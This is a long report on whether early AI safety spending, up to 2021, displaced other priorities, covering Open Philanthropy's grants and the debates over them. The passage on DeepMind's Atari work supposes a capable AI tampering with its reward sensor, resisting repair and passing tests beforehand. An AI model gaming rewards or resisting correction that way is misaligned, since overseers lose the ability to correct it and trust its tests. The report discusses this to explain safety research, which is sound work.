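# Did early investment in AI safety research come at the expense of other priorities?

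## What the claim says and what would make it true

AI safety research aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. It includes technical research on how such systems behave and governance research on the rules that should govern them. From the mid-2000s, a small group of donors and researchers put money and careers into it, although the systems they worried about did not yet exist. Critics objected that the same money and careers could have done more good on other problems, such as malaria, pandemics, or the harm that existing AI was already doing. The dispute is about the early years, up to the end of 2021, before ChatGPT drew wide public attention to AI.

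Dylan Matthews's Vox article *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (August 2015) gave the objection a wide audience. He had just attended a conference at Google's campus for effective altruists, who try to find and fund the ways of doing good that achieve the most per dollar or hour. Matthews admired the movement. He traced its origins to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs money to global health programmes with measured results, and he thought it had already saved lives. But he wrote that a movement that had started with global poverty was increasingly turning to computer science and paying researchers to prevent an AI apocalypse. Several people at the conference told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison. He suspected that computer scientists had talked one another into believing that computer science would save the world.

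The "rounding error" remark comes from an argument about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had estimated that the future could contain 10^52 human lives of a hundred years each. With that many lives at stake, even a minute cut in the chance of extinction would save far more lives in expectation than bed nets can. Matthews replied that nobody can estimate such minute cuts, in a passage the blogger Scott Alexander quoted at length in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015). If $1,000 lowers the risk by 10^-17, it saves an expected 10^35 lives. If it lowers the risk by something like 10^-66, it saves practically nobody, and Matthews saw no way to tell which figure was right. Philosophers use the term Pascal's Mugging for this kind of problem, in which a large enough payoff seems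 to justify an action however unlikely it is to succeed.

### The movement's reply

Replies came within days. Alexander thought 10^-66 was not an honest estimate of any probability. To get a number that small, he had to imagine a tornado, a meteorite and a terrorist bomb all striking a researcher in the same second, as he held his second winning lottery ticket on the day of a tied presidential election. Carey (2015), in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, denied that the case for safety work depended on tiny probabilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then the best-known charity in the field, had rejected that reasoning years before. Carey noted that the median AI researcher gave even odds of human-level AI somewhere between 2035 and 2050. He added that the case didn't require future people to count as much as living ones. If each of the next dozen generations mattered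 a tenth as much as the present one, together they would outweigh everyone now alive. In the comments, a reader who had also been at the conference defended Matthews, saying that he had reported what attendees told him, not what MIRI believed. The reader had heard the same things there.

In a further post on Slate Star Codex, Alexander cited a survey of 813 effective altruists, of whom 77 had given to MIRI and 211 to the Against Malaria Foundation. He thought the sample leaned towards AI, because the websites concerned with AI risk had done most to publicise the survey. Respondents' top concern was global poverty, and AI risk came fifth out of ten. He estimated that the world gave about $50 billion a year to fight poverty and less than $5 million to AI risk. On those figures, someone who told donors to choose AI was only saying that it should get more than one ten-thousandth of the money.

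These numbers are some evidence against the claim that AI had captured the movement. They are weaker evidence against the fear that AI was starting to capture it. As a commenter pointed out, "taking over" describes a trend, and Alexander had data from only one year. He replied that he would bet on AI's share falling, because so many of the movement's first recruits had come from circles that had long discussed AI risk, but he conceded that he had only impressions to go on. The survey also counted how many people donated, rather than how much they gave.

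Most of this exchange was about whether safety research was worth funding. Hardly anyone asked what donors would otherwise have done with the money. Jeff Kaufman's *Pluralism in Effective Altruism* (2015) did, even though Kaufman thought the AI-risk advocates were wrong. He argued that even if their research was a big waste, its donors would probably have spent the money on themselves, as most people do, if they had never heard of effective altruism. He granted that a few donors had switched from Oxfam to MIRI, but said that far more people had joined the movement and sharply raised their giving to poverty charities.

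Kaufman gave no figures, and his answer depends on what he imagines would have happened otherwise. He imagined a world without the effective altruism movement. A critic could remove only the AI part of the movement, and ask what a person who had already pledged a tenth of their income would have done if nobody had mentioned AI. That person might well have bought bed nets. Both comparisons are legitimate, but Kaufman's tests whether effective altruism as a whole left the poor with less, and Matthews was complaining about the turn to AI within it.

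### Four resources, four comparisons

"Resources" covers several things that behave quite differently, and the claim needs splitting accordingly.

Matthews mostly had money in mind, and the natural comparison is with spending on global health and animal welfare, the causes he had known the movement for. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* makes the same charge more harshly, saying that the movement marketed itself as a source of evidence-based charities for the global poor, then moved on to AI. If that is what happened, it bears on whether AI safety took money from other causes as well as on the movement's honesty, because the people who came for the bed nets are the ones whose money would otherwise have gone to bed nets. Kaufman's reply is still the main answer from the other side.

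The claim has to be considered separately for people and money, because a person can do only one full-time job and some skills are scarcer than money. In Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022), the AI researcher Timnit Gebru complained that effective altruism's career advisers, 80,000 Hours, ranked technical safety research and AI governance as their top two careers, and that the movement paid for recruitment on elite campuses. A report in the Anchorage Daily News, *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), described a Stanford student group whose founder planned in 2022 to "funnel" promising students into the field. Both accounts describe recruitment at or just after the end of the early period.

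Other catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics, most plausibly lost out, since they draw on the same pool of people. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who takes AI risk very seriously, suggests in *Ajeya's quick takes* that a number of the movement's generalists should probably move from AI safety to biosecurity. Her advice applies to the next person to choose, not to those who chose before 2022. Kaufman's reply also applies to careers, because he thought the movement made people more serious about doing good and so enlarged the pool. *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews 2026) offers a little anecdotal support. Matthews recalls three people he met at the 2015 conference who became prominent in the field. One was doing AI work at Google, one was writing a philosophy doctorate, and one was a software engineer at PayPal. None of them was leaving a malaria programme, though three people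 are a small sample.

For public and political attention, the competing priority is present-day AI harms such as bias, surveillance, disinformation and job loss. The economist Daron Acemoglu made this case during the early period, in July 2021, when he asked readers to recognise the harm AI was already doing and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". Alexander criticised that argument in detail in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* (2021). Two years later, Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (2023) made much the same argument as Acemoglu, and Price and Connelly argued against the editorial in *Nature and the Machines* (2023). Swoboda, Chomanski, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) have since examined this distraction argument as a piece of formal reasoning.

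Alexander's fuller answer to Acemoglu, *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2021), borrows a distinction from economics. Two topics can be complements, so that concern about one raises concern about the other, as seems true of police brutality and police fabrication of evidence. They can also be substitutes, so that concern about one reduces concern about the other, or they can be unrelated. Alexander asks why the two kinds of AI risk should be the only substitutes in public life, when nobody tells campaigners against nuclear war to worry about the civil war in Ethiopia instead. The question is a good one, but it relies on what people find odd to say. Space in columns and time in committee hearings are limited, and whether talk of extinction left less time for talk of bias has to be measured.

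Early investment could also have come at the expense of other work within safety research. A person can believe that the field deserved all its funding and still think it spent its first decade on the wrong problems. The main early technical agenda was agent foundations, mathematical research on how an ideal reasoning agent would behave. Carey's reply to Matthews shows that there were alternatives even in 2015: Stuart Russell's proposal to favour a form of reinforcement learning over the fine-tuning of deep neural networks, work on strategy and forecasting, and outreach to politicians. Money and researchers already committed to safety would quite likely have stayed in it, so pursuing one agenda should have taken more from the others than from work on malaria.

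Evidence about one of these comparisons can be irrelevant to another, and sometimes it points the opposite way. In the clearest example, Alexander's 2021 post argued that critics like Acemoglu could never redirect safety money to algorithmic bias, because it came from people motivated by existential risk, such as the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-making fund. If they had given up on AI, he thought, they would probably have funded work on nuclear war or pandemics. If he was right, safety research took almost nothing from work on present-day AI harms but a good deal from pandemic prevention.

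*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that people focused on AI's present harms and people focused on AI safety also disagree about resources. The first group complains of a "resource imbalance" in money, talent and influence. Some in the second group deny that the imbalance exists, and the two groups disagree about how far resources are zero-sum. The paper traces much of the dispute to an underlying disagreement over how likely uncontrollable AI is. That may explain why the dispute is heated, but the likelihood of catastrophe has no bearing on where a particular grant would otherwise have gone.

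### How to tell whether a priority lost anything

The rest of this report uses three terms. The opportunity cost of using a resource is the value of its best alternative use. The counterfactual impact of an action is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. The displacement share is the fraction of a resource spent on safety that would otherwise have gone to a named priority, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it).

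Opportunity cost and displacement are easy to confuse. Suppose a rich donor gives $1 million to safety research and would otherwise have bought a boat. The best use of the money might have been to save several hundred children from malaria, and in that sense the gift had a high opportunity cost. But malaria charities lost nothing, and their displacement share is 0, because the donor would not have given them the money anyway.

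With these terms the claim becomes a multiplication:

**loss to a priority = amount spent on safety × displacement share × value per unit in that priority**

The unit is a dollar for money, a working year for people, and something like a news story or an hour of a legislature's time for attention. The value has to be that of the *next* unit, because a priority lost only the extra grant, and extra grants often achieve less than the average one. Each priority needs its own displacement share. For a given sum of money, the shares cannot add up to more than 1, so a critic cannot count the same dollar as taken in full from both malaria and pandemic work.

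All three factors are open to dispute, including the amount spent. In 2015, Alexander put the field's whole budget at under $5 million a year. Gebru counted the $1 billion that backers pledged to OpenAI that year and the $704 million that Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, had raised by 2022. Her total is hundreds of times larger, but a good part of that money paid for building AI systems, so whether it was "spent on safety" depends on the definition. Investors looking for a return were perhaps unlikely to have given it to a health charity anyway.

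If the displacement share is close to 0, even a very large sum did little harm to a priority. Much of the useful evidence therefore concerns this share, but it is hard to get because financial records don't show how the money would otherwise have been spent.

A fall in a cause's share of a budget does not by itself show that the cause lost funding. Suppose a foundation gives 100 to global health and nothing to AI safety, and some years later gives 180 to health and 120 to safety. Health's share has fallen from 100% to 60%, but health programmes receive 80 more than before.

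The reverse case, in which safety displaces health spending without any grant shrinking, is harder to spot. Suppose the foundation's budget doubles from 100 to 200, health receives 100 in both years, and safety receives all of the growth. If half of that growth would otherwise have gone to health, health programmes are 50 worse off. Endowments complicate the comparison, since a dollar that a foundation gives to safety this year may come out of a health grant it would have made ten years later. Actual spending has to be compared with what would have been spent otherwise, and last year's accounts are only a rough guide to that.

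Some critics charge that early safety work did direct harm, whether or not it took money or attention from other priorities. Gebru also held that safety money helped start a race to build larger and more harmful models. The Nature editorial made a similar point, that talk of all-powerful machines spurs nations to compete and weakens the case for regulating the industry. If these charges are true, the harm should be weighed against the work's benefits, separately from anything the work displaced.

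### A cost is not yet a mistake

The claim that early AI safety research came at the expense of other priorities is trivially true if it means only that the resources had other uses, because that is true of any spending. Money spent on bed nets, for example, could have gone to vaccines. It becomes a serious claim when it specifies which priority lost out and by how much.

Even if the claim is true, a critic who calls the choice a mistake must also compare the loss with the counterfactual impact of the safety work, which may be much smaller than its visible output if other people would soon have done the same research. A large loss could have been justified, and a donor who displaced nothing may still have chosen badly if a better use of the money was available.

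The answer can also depend on whether one judges by what people knew at the time or by how things turned out. Matthews wrote in 2026 that he had been plainly wrong to dismiss the people he met at that conference. He now works for Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025). He retracted his judgment of their bet on the technology, but that does not settle whether the world's poor received less because of it.

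## How early funding and research agendas were chosen

The first choices involved very little money. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (called MIRI since 2013) to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI. He soon decided that such an AI would be disastrous unless someone first worked out how to give it the right goals. By 2005 the institute had turned to that problem, which is why some chronologies date its founding to that year. Also in 2005, Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where a small group of academics studied risks to humanity's long-term future, including AI.

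The Singularity Institute's budget for 2009 was $541,080. Even if its donors would otherwise have given every dollar to malaria charities (a displacement share of 1), those charities would have lost about half a million dollars that year. Much larger sums followed only after advisers to a billionaire's foundation examined the institute, turned it down, and then changed their minds about the cause.

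### Karnofsky turns the institute down

After repeated requests from GiveWell's readers, Holden Karnofsky, one of GiveWell's two executive directors, took on an evaluation of the Singularity Institute. He had experience judging health charities, so he was well placed to compare AI safety with global health.

Karnofsky's first impressions were mixed. He wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor to do good. In 2011 he discussed the matter with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the institute (GiveWell, 2011). Tallinn hoped for tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it strayed from expected behaviour. When Tallinn conceded that nobody could yet put an exact value on such tools, Karnofsky answered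 that this was exactly his issue.

A year later Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, set out three objections at length. The institute wanted a theory of "Friendly" AI, meaning a proof that a superintelligent machine's goals fitted human ones. Karnofsky thought that switching on such a machine would very probably end in catastrophe even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent people had checked the proof, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way, and this one could not be tested before the machine was switched on.

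Karnofsky also thought the institute had ignored a safer design, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and displays it, and the user decides whether to take it. An agent works out the best action and then carries it out. Since programmers could nearly always separate the calculating from the acting, he expected very intelligent software to work as a tool too. Such a tool could then help people study safety. Yudkowsky had argued earlier that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide what to learn and how to think. Karnofsky found this too vague to answer his point.

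His last objection was that the institute had bet on one very specific future. He thought there was an over 90% chance that its distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless, and he compared some of its work to designing Facebook before anyone used the internet.

Karnofsky doubted the organisation as well as its theory. It had few impressive endorsements and few ways to tell whether it was doing well, and in 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He advised donors not to give, and thought that withholding money would probably serve the institute's mission better. Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, read a draft and agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered in writing.

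Karnofsky suggested a donor-advised fund, rather than bed nets, for donors who were set on existential risk. The fund would have had "existential risk" in its name and held their charitable money until they chose a better charity in the same cause. He did hope that if the institute failed to improve, its supporters would put their resources into other ways of doing good, which might have included some of GiveWell's. But he already rated existential risk as a fairly promising cause and planned to look into it further.

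### Why he changed his mind

Four years later, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that he had hesitated since first hearing the argument in 2007 because so few people with relevant expertise worried about the danger. He had guessed that the experts had good reasons they hadn't bothered to explain. Then he got to know researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, saw how people received Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and heard reports of a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, so the experts' silence was only weak evidence that the risk was unreal.

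His views also changed in two broader ways. He became less insistent on quick feedback after reading the history of philanthropy, where he found many cases in which a donor had achieved a great deal mainly by thinking ahead. He also came to trust the effective altruism community more, because the causes that excited it tended to look good when he investigated them.

Little in this summary answers the 2012 objections. Karnofsky mentions the tool–agent distinction only as a reason he had once imagined experts might have. He mostly changed his mind about whose judgment deserved weight. That may have been sensible, but it made him more dependent on the people he now trusted, many of whom already cared about AI risk.

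### Puerto Rico and Elon Musk's $10 million

The Future of Life Institute, a new charity that Tallinn had co-founded, held the Puerto Rico conference from 2 to 5 January 2015. It brought leading AI researchers together with people who worried about the technology's long-term effects. The institute's *January 2015 newsletter* (2015) reported that the conference resulted in an open letter on research priorities and $10 million from Elon Musk for a worldwide research programme. In Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), Musk said he donated because leading AI researchers were calling safety important and he agreed with them. In 2012, Karnofsky had noted the lack of such endorsements.

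Musk paid for an open competition instead of giving the money to the existing institutes, and most of the money was for technical research, with the rest for economics, law, ethics and policy, according to Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2015). A panel of experts reviewed the proposals. The format favoured academics who could describe a project that other AI researchers would respect, so choosing it helped set the early research agenda as well as who received the money.

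Open Philanthropy entered the field through this competition. It had begun as GiveWell Labs, the part of GiveWell that looked for opportunities outside its usual fields. Its main funder was Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the project had named AI risk a priority cause in March of that year. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* records that in August the project added $1,186,000 to Musk's programme, whose first round was to hand out about $6 million. The grant was meant to let the institute fund more of the high-quality proposals it had received, so it paid for projects that Musk's money would probably not have covered. Daniel Dewey, who had helped run the competition, later became Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI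 risk.

### The decision of 2016

The following year Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky judged the cause by the criteria the organisation applied to all its causes: how important, neglected and tractable a problem is.

He considered the issue important because of what he called transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, though he thought it might also be more than a century away. People could misuse such a system, or it could cause a catastrophe by pursuing a badly specified goal. He didn't think a catastrophic accident was likely, but he argued that, even after accounting for the low odds, the stakes were higher than those of any American policy issue the organisation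 had taken on.

As for neglect, he knew of no other private donor giving as much as Musk, and Musk had moved on to OpenAI, a new research company. His biggest doubt had long been whether the work was tractable. He had once believed that AI would change so much before it became dangerous that any early technical work would be useless. The chance that advanced AI would arrive early weakened that argument, and conversations with researchers had persuaded him that some problems were worth working on whenever it arrived.

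Karnofsky also considered present-day and near-term AI harms but ranked them lower. He expected job losses and rising inequality to come gradually, leaving time to respond, and he thought they were less extreme than a global catastrophe and somewhat less neglected. Better surveillance and self-driving cars interested him mainly as a side benefit of working on AI. He thought the AI systems of 2016 posed few risks and did significant good, and he feared that early regulation would do harm. Critics such as Timnit Gebru reject that view of existing systems. The passage is relevant to displacement because it records a funder comparing the two kinds of AI risk and choosing one. It does not establish that Open Philanthropy would have funded work on bias or job loss if it had never heard of superintelligence.

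He thought he was committing time more than money. Senior staff hours were scarcer than dollars, and he committed more of them to AI that year than to any other area, although the field had few grants that were ready to make. Open Philanthropy was also working on immigration policy, macroeconomic policy, farm animal welfare and pandemic preparedness. Those programmes were the most likely to lose out from the decision, at least for a year, and no list of grants would show that loss.

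Karnofsky published his doubts too. He worried that his closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community formed an "echo chamber". To test his views, he and his colleagues spoke with 25 of the 35 AI researchers they approached. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, but a few prominent researchers they suspected of being sceptical declined to talk, so the sample probably overrepresented people who agreed with them. He also saw a risk that well-funded AI companies might end up doing all the relevant work themselves, making the new grants unnecessary.

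### Three large grants

The first of the large grants went to a new academic centre led by Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks. Open Philanthropy's staff recommended $5,555,550 over five years and explained why in *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016). They wanted to build a field, and thought a well-funded centre at a major university would help researchers learn about AI safety and perhaps make careers in it, and would help establish it as a normal part of computer science. Their study of past philanthropy suggested that donors who had created new fields had very often founded academic centres. They also thought Russell cared more about the risks from AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic they knew.

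Open Philanthropy's write-up of its grant for Russell's centre contains an unusual amount of evidence about what would have happened without the grant. Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the American defence research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. He had committed most of this or soon would, and he did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new money. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for that decision because it was months away and the competition was strong. The centre therefore very probably would not have opened in 2016 without Open Philanthropy's grant, though a government grant might have made it possible later. Open Philanthropy's staff gave a 50% chance that within two years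 the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation.

Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015. When it approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, Open Philanthropy instead proposed $30 million in general support, at $10 million a year for three years, and a board seat for Karnofsky. He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. In *OpenAI general support* (2017), Open Philanthropy's staff wrote that they expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the work the money funded. They acknowledged that OpenAI was then working mostly on advancing AI itself. Whether the $30 million counts as spending on safety therefore depends on whether one classifies it by the work it funded or by the partnership it gave Open Philanthropy.

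Open Philanthropy wanted to get close to an organisation that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art, and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best, but it knew too little about a third company, Vicarious, to be sure. Google already owned DeepMind, so it is hard to see how a charity could have obtained a comparable role there.

Staff expected the size of the grant to surprise people. They argued that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on events than any group that worked only on safety. They didn't trust their own forecasts more than ten years out, so they preferred being in a position to react over betting on any one line of research. OpenAI also had other large sources of money, so the grant would not make it dependent on a single donor, which they worried about with other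 safety groups. They added that explaining their full thinking would be "prohibitively difficult".

At its launch, OpenAI had stressed spreading AI widely, while Open Philanthropy thought that keeping some breakthroughs secure might prove important. OpenAI's later statements had moved closer to that view, and Open Philanthropy's staff knew of no clear disagreement that remained. They also disclosed close personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

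An anonymous commenter in the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* recalled Altman's attitude as a friendly invitation that Open Philanthropy was free to decline, and said it was a misunderstanding to think that its $30 million grant had helped bring OpenAI into existence. OpenAI was more than a year old by then, so the commenter is right about the founding at least. The grant was 3% of the $1 billion that backers had pledged, but TechCrunch later reported that only about $133 million in donations ever arrived, which would make the grant more than a fifth of the total. OpenAI could have survived without it and still have done noticeably less.

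The largest early grant went to policy research. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Muehlhauser, who had led the Singularity Institute when Karnofsky criticised it, investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy. According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, staff expected governments to intervene more in AI as it advanced, and worried that American security officials confused technological superiority with safety, since a country that raced ahead could still suffer an accident or set off an arms race.

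Open Philanthropy's staff based much of their case for the grant on the centre's director, Jason Matheny, who had run the research agency of the American intelligence services and had earlier worked for years in global health. They wrote that they would have to reconsider their support if he left. They also feared that the grant was premature, and that the centre might lead officials to associate AI with security and so bring on the early regulation that staff wanted to avoid. They still called the grant an excellent bet. They noted that, even with this grant, Open Philanthropy gave less each year to AI than to global health or to scientific research.

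That remark is as close as any of the three write-ups comes to comparing AI with health. In each one, staff compared the grant with other ways of reducing AI risk. This is to be expected from a foundation with separate programmes, which decides how much each programme matters before it picks grants. The write-ups therefore cannot show whether the $55 million would have gone to health without an AI programme. They are better evidence about competition within safety research, because there the donors named the options they passed over.

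### From agent foundations to neural networks

Early safety researchers disagreed about whether anyone could usefully study the safety of machines that did not exist yet, and about what to study in the meantime. MIRI chose the mathematics of agent foundations. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a transcript of a meeting with Karnofsky, Yudkowsky said he planned to write up the open problems as quickly as he could, and Muehlhauser described workshops to attract people with the skills to solve them. Christiano was developing a result from a November 2012 workshop.

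That result is fairly representative of the work. A machine that rewrites itself has to reason about its own beliefs. Classical logic makes this difficult because, as the logician Alfred Tarski proved, no consistent and sufficiently expressive formal language can define truth for its own sentences. Christiano and his colleagues replaced truth with probability and showed that a system could assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities, with an arbitrarily small error. The work didn't involve a working AI, but a theorem of this kind was attractive because it might hold for any sufficiently capable reasoner, however it was built.

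Other researchers wanted to start from existing machine learning. Karnofsky gave an example in his 2016 case for the cause. DeepMind had trained a program to play Atari games by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns whatever behaviour brings it the most reward, here the game score. A much more capable system acting in the real world might discover that it could tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, and then resist anyone who tried to repair the sensor. This would be a formally correct solution to the problem its designers had set. The system might also pass every test beforehand, because tampering becomes possible only once it is capable enough and has enough access to the world. Researchers could start studying such failures in small systems straight away.

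In June 2016 a group of machine learning researchers set out an agenda of this sort in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. At least three of the six, Amodei, Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, were advisers to Open Philanthropy. According to Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Amodei and Steinhardt had gone with Karnofsky to discuss strategy with MIRI in 2013. Open Philanthropy was therefore taking advice from people who had their own research agenda. It could hardly have avoided this, since almost nobody else was interested in the risks and also knew machine learning.

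Karnofsky favored work on concrete problems because he thought it would draw technically trained people into the field, and that they might do important work later even if their first results didn't matter. This reasoning counted against MIRI. Dewey explained in 2017 that MIRI's work on agent foundations had won little support among AI researchers and so would not attract many newcomers. He also thought MIRI was already about the right size. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017. In 2017 it also promised $30 million to OpenAI and gave almost $10 million to university groups.

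The Berkeley grant was about eleven times MIRI's first one, but it covered five years, at roughly $1.1 million a year, so comparing the totals slightly exaggerates the preference for Berkeley. The preference was still real, and it is the clearest case in this history of one line of safety research losing to another. Dewey and his colleagues had considered giving MIRI more but decided against it.

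Events then strengthened the case for research on neural networks, the layered systems that learn from large amounts of data. In 2017 Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues published an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of a system's attempts at a task, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the system trains on those predictions. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues published detailed work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. By then many researchers expected dangerous AI to come from larger versions of existing networks. They called making such systems safe "prosaic alignment", because it assumed no new theory of intelligence. MIRI continued technical research until 2024, when it turned to communications and policy.

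A "genealogy" of the field published in 2026 gives rough figures for the shift. It lists 323 events, such as foundings, papers and grants, and 129 actors between 2005 and June 2026. One category, foundations and strategy, covers agent foundations, forecasting, research on how AI could learn human values, and work like Bostrom's on humanity's future. Its share of events fell from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while the share for technical safety work rose to about 60%.

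The 67% for the first period is six of only nine events the compiler found, and the 6% for the last period is about five of 82 events apart from grants. On these counts, the amount of foundational work barely shrank while the field as a whole grew much larger. The compiler also warns that the dataset includes only what the search found, and that the search covered recent years in far more detail. The direction of the change is believable because the grants and the papers both show it, but the exact figures are not a reliable measure of the field.

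The compiler also compared grants with papers, and the result gave less support to the idea that donors underfunded theory. Agent foundations had received more grant money than its number of papers would predict, while interpretability had received only about $1 million in itemised grants, although papers on it were multiplying. Both figures are uncertain, because the term "agent foundations" was late to appear in the titles and abstracts that the compiler searched, and AI companies funded much of the interpretability work themselves.

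### Whose history?

People who describe this period agree on most of the events but disagree sharply about why they happened. In 2026, a researcher who had joined DeepMind in 2018 and later took up agent foundations published the harshest account from inside the field. The researcher argues that the field began with a rare ability to think clearly about machines that did not exist, then gave it up for prestige. In this account, Karnofsky dismissed MIRI for years because important people thought it silly, changed his mind when they did, and then gave most of the money to prestigious institutions instead of to those who had seen the problem first. The researcher also argues that the field went on to speed up the technology it feared.

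The donors' writings largely confirm the facts behind this criticism. Karnofsky said that the lack of endorsements had influenced him and that the reception of Bostrom's book had helped change his mind. But he described this as looking for expertise, and he considered what the critic calls deference a safeguard. Open Philanthropy would not have joined the 2015 competition if non-technical staff had been choosing the winners. The two sides disagree mainly about emphasis and about whether machine learning researchers in 2016 were good judges of a problem that most of them had never studied.

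Part of the disagreement is about whether MIRI still planned in 2016 to build a self-improving Friendly AI itself, with a small team. Defenders of the donors point out that it had once planned to, so a larger grant that year might have paid for the attempt. The evidence that it still had the plan is a statement from about 2013 that MIRI never clearly withdrew, and a former employee's recollection of a later recruiting drive. MIRI's admirers want stronger evidence. They add that the plan's first step was to solve the theory, and that a team stuck on that step would have done little harm. The answer matters to anyone who thinks the money went to the wrong agenda, because it determines what the donors rejected.

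Academics have paid more attention to the AI safety community than to any single decision. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes overlapping groups whose online forums, career advice, forecasts and prize competitions both recruit new members and strengthen shared beliefs. The grant records contain plenty of evidence for this. Dewey had worked with MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute before he joined Open Philanthropy. Helen Toner, a member of the Georgetown centre's founding team, had earlier worked for Open Philanthropy and then held a research affiliation with Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI. Karnofsky had a similar concern when he feared an echo chamber. People with such close ties may not have reached their shared beliefs independently, although this does not make those beliefs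 false.

Gebru, in her Wired essay, and Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who published a map of the field's funding in October 2026, say a few rich donors built the field to suit their own concerns. That description is largely accurate for the early years. Musk, Tallinn and Moskovitz supplied much of the money, and the genealogy's compiler found that almost all funding came from philanthropy until governments began contributing around 2023. Karnofsky himself gave the lack of other funders as a reason to step in, while the critics consider the small number of donors a reason to distrust the resulting field.

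Factual differences between these accounts often come from what each one counts. Gebru's total includes the whole $1 billion pledged to OpenAI, more than seven times the amount TechCrunch found donors had given. Some histories call Open Philanthropy the first big donor, but Musk's $10 million came in January 2015, seven months before Open Philanthropy's first grant, and was over eight times as large. The genealogy's compiler lists Berkeley's $5.6 million as a two-year grant, but the original write-up lists it as a five-year grant. The write-ups are the best source for amounts and dates but need more caution on motives, because Open Philanthropy's staff wrote them to explain their own choices, and the recipients at Berkeley, OpenAI and Georgetown reviewed the text before it was published.

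## What other fields show about new causes displacing old ones

Nobody ran an experiment on early AI safety funding, and nobody can observe what would have happened if Open Philanthropy had ignored AI in 2016. But economists have studied the same problem in other settings, where a new demand for money or people arrived suddenly and they could measure its effect on existing ones. They call this displacement "crowding out", and how much of it they expect depends on what is scarce.

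In the fixed-budget model, a donor has settled on a sum to give away, so every dollar for a new cause comes from an old one, and the displacement shares of the other causes add up to 1. In the growing-budget model, the new cause leads people to give more than they otherwise would have, and the old causes lose nothing. In the fixed-supply model, the limit is the number of researchers. Training a researcher takes years, so in the short run extra money mostly raises pay or pulls researchers out of other work. A field can fit the growing-budget model for money and the fixed-supply model for researchers at the same time.

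### Giving after disasters

Tornadoes provide something close to a natural experiment on charitable giving, because nobody can predict where they will strike. In *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, Deryugina and Marx (2020) studied the 327 tornadoes that killed at least one person in the United States between 2002 and 2017. They used charitable deductions on tax returns from about 27,000 ZIP Codes to test whether people gave more in years when a deadly tornado hit their state. They focused on households more than 20 miles from the tornado's path, because closer ones might have lost income or helped in ways other than giving money.

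Each death raised those households' total giving by an estimated $2.21 million, whereas a fixed giving budget would have meant no increase. The standard error was $1.09 million, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from under $0.1 million to over $4.3 million. Deryugina and Marx also checked the receipts of charities where the donors lived and found no significant fall.

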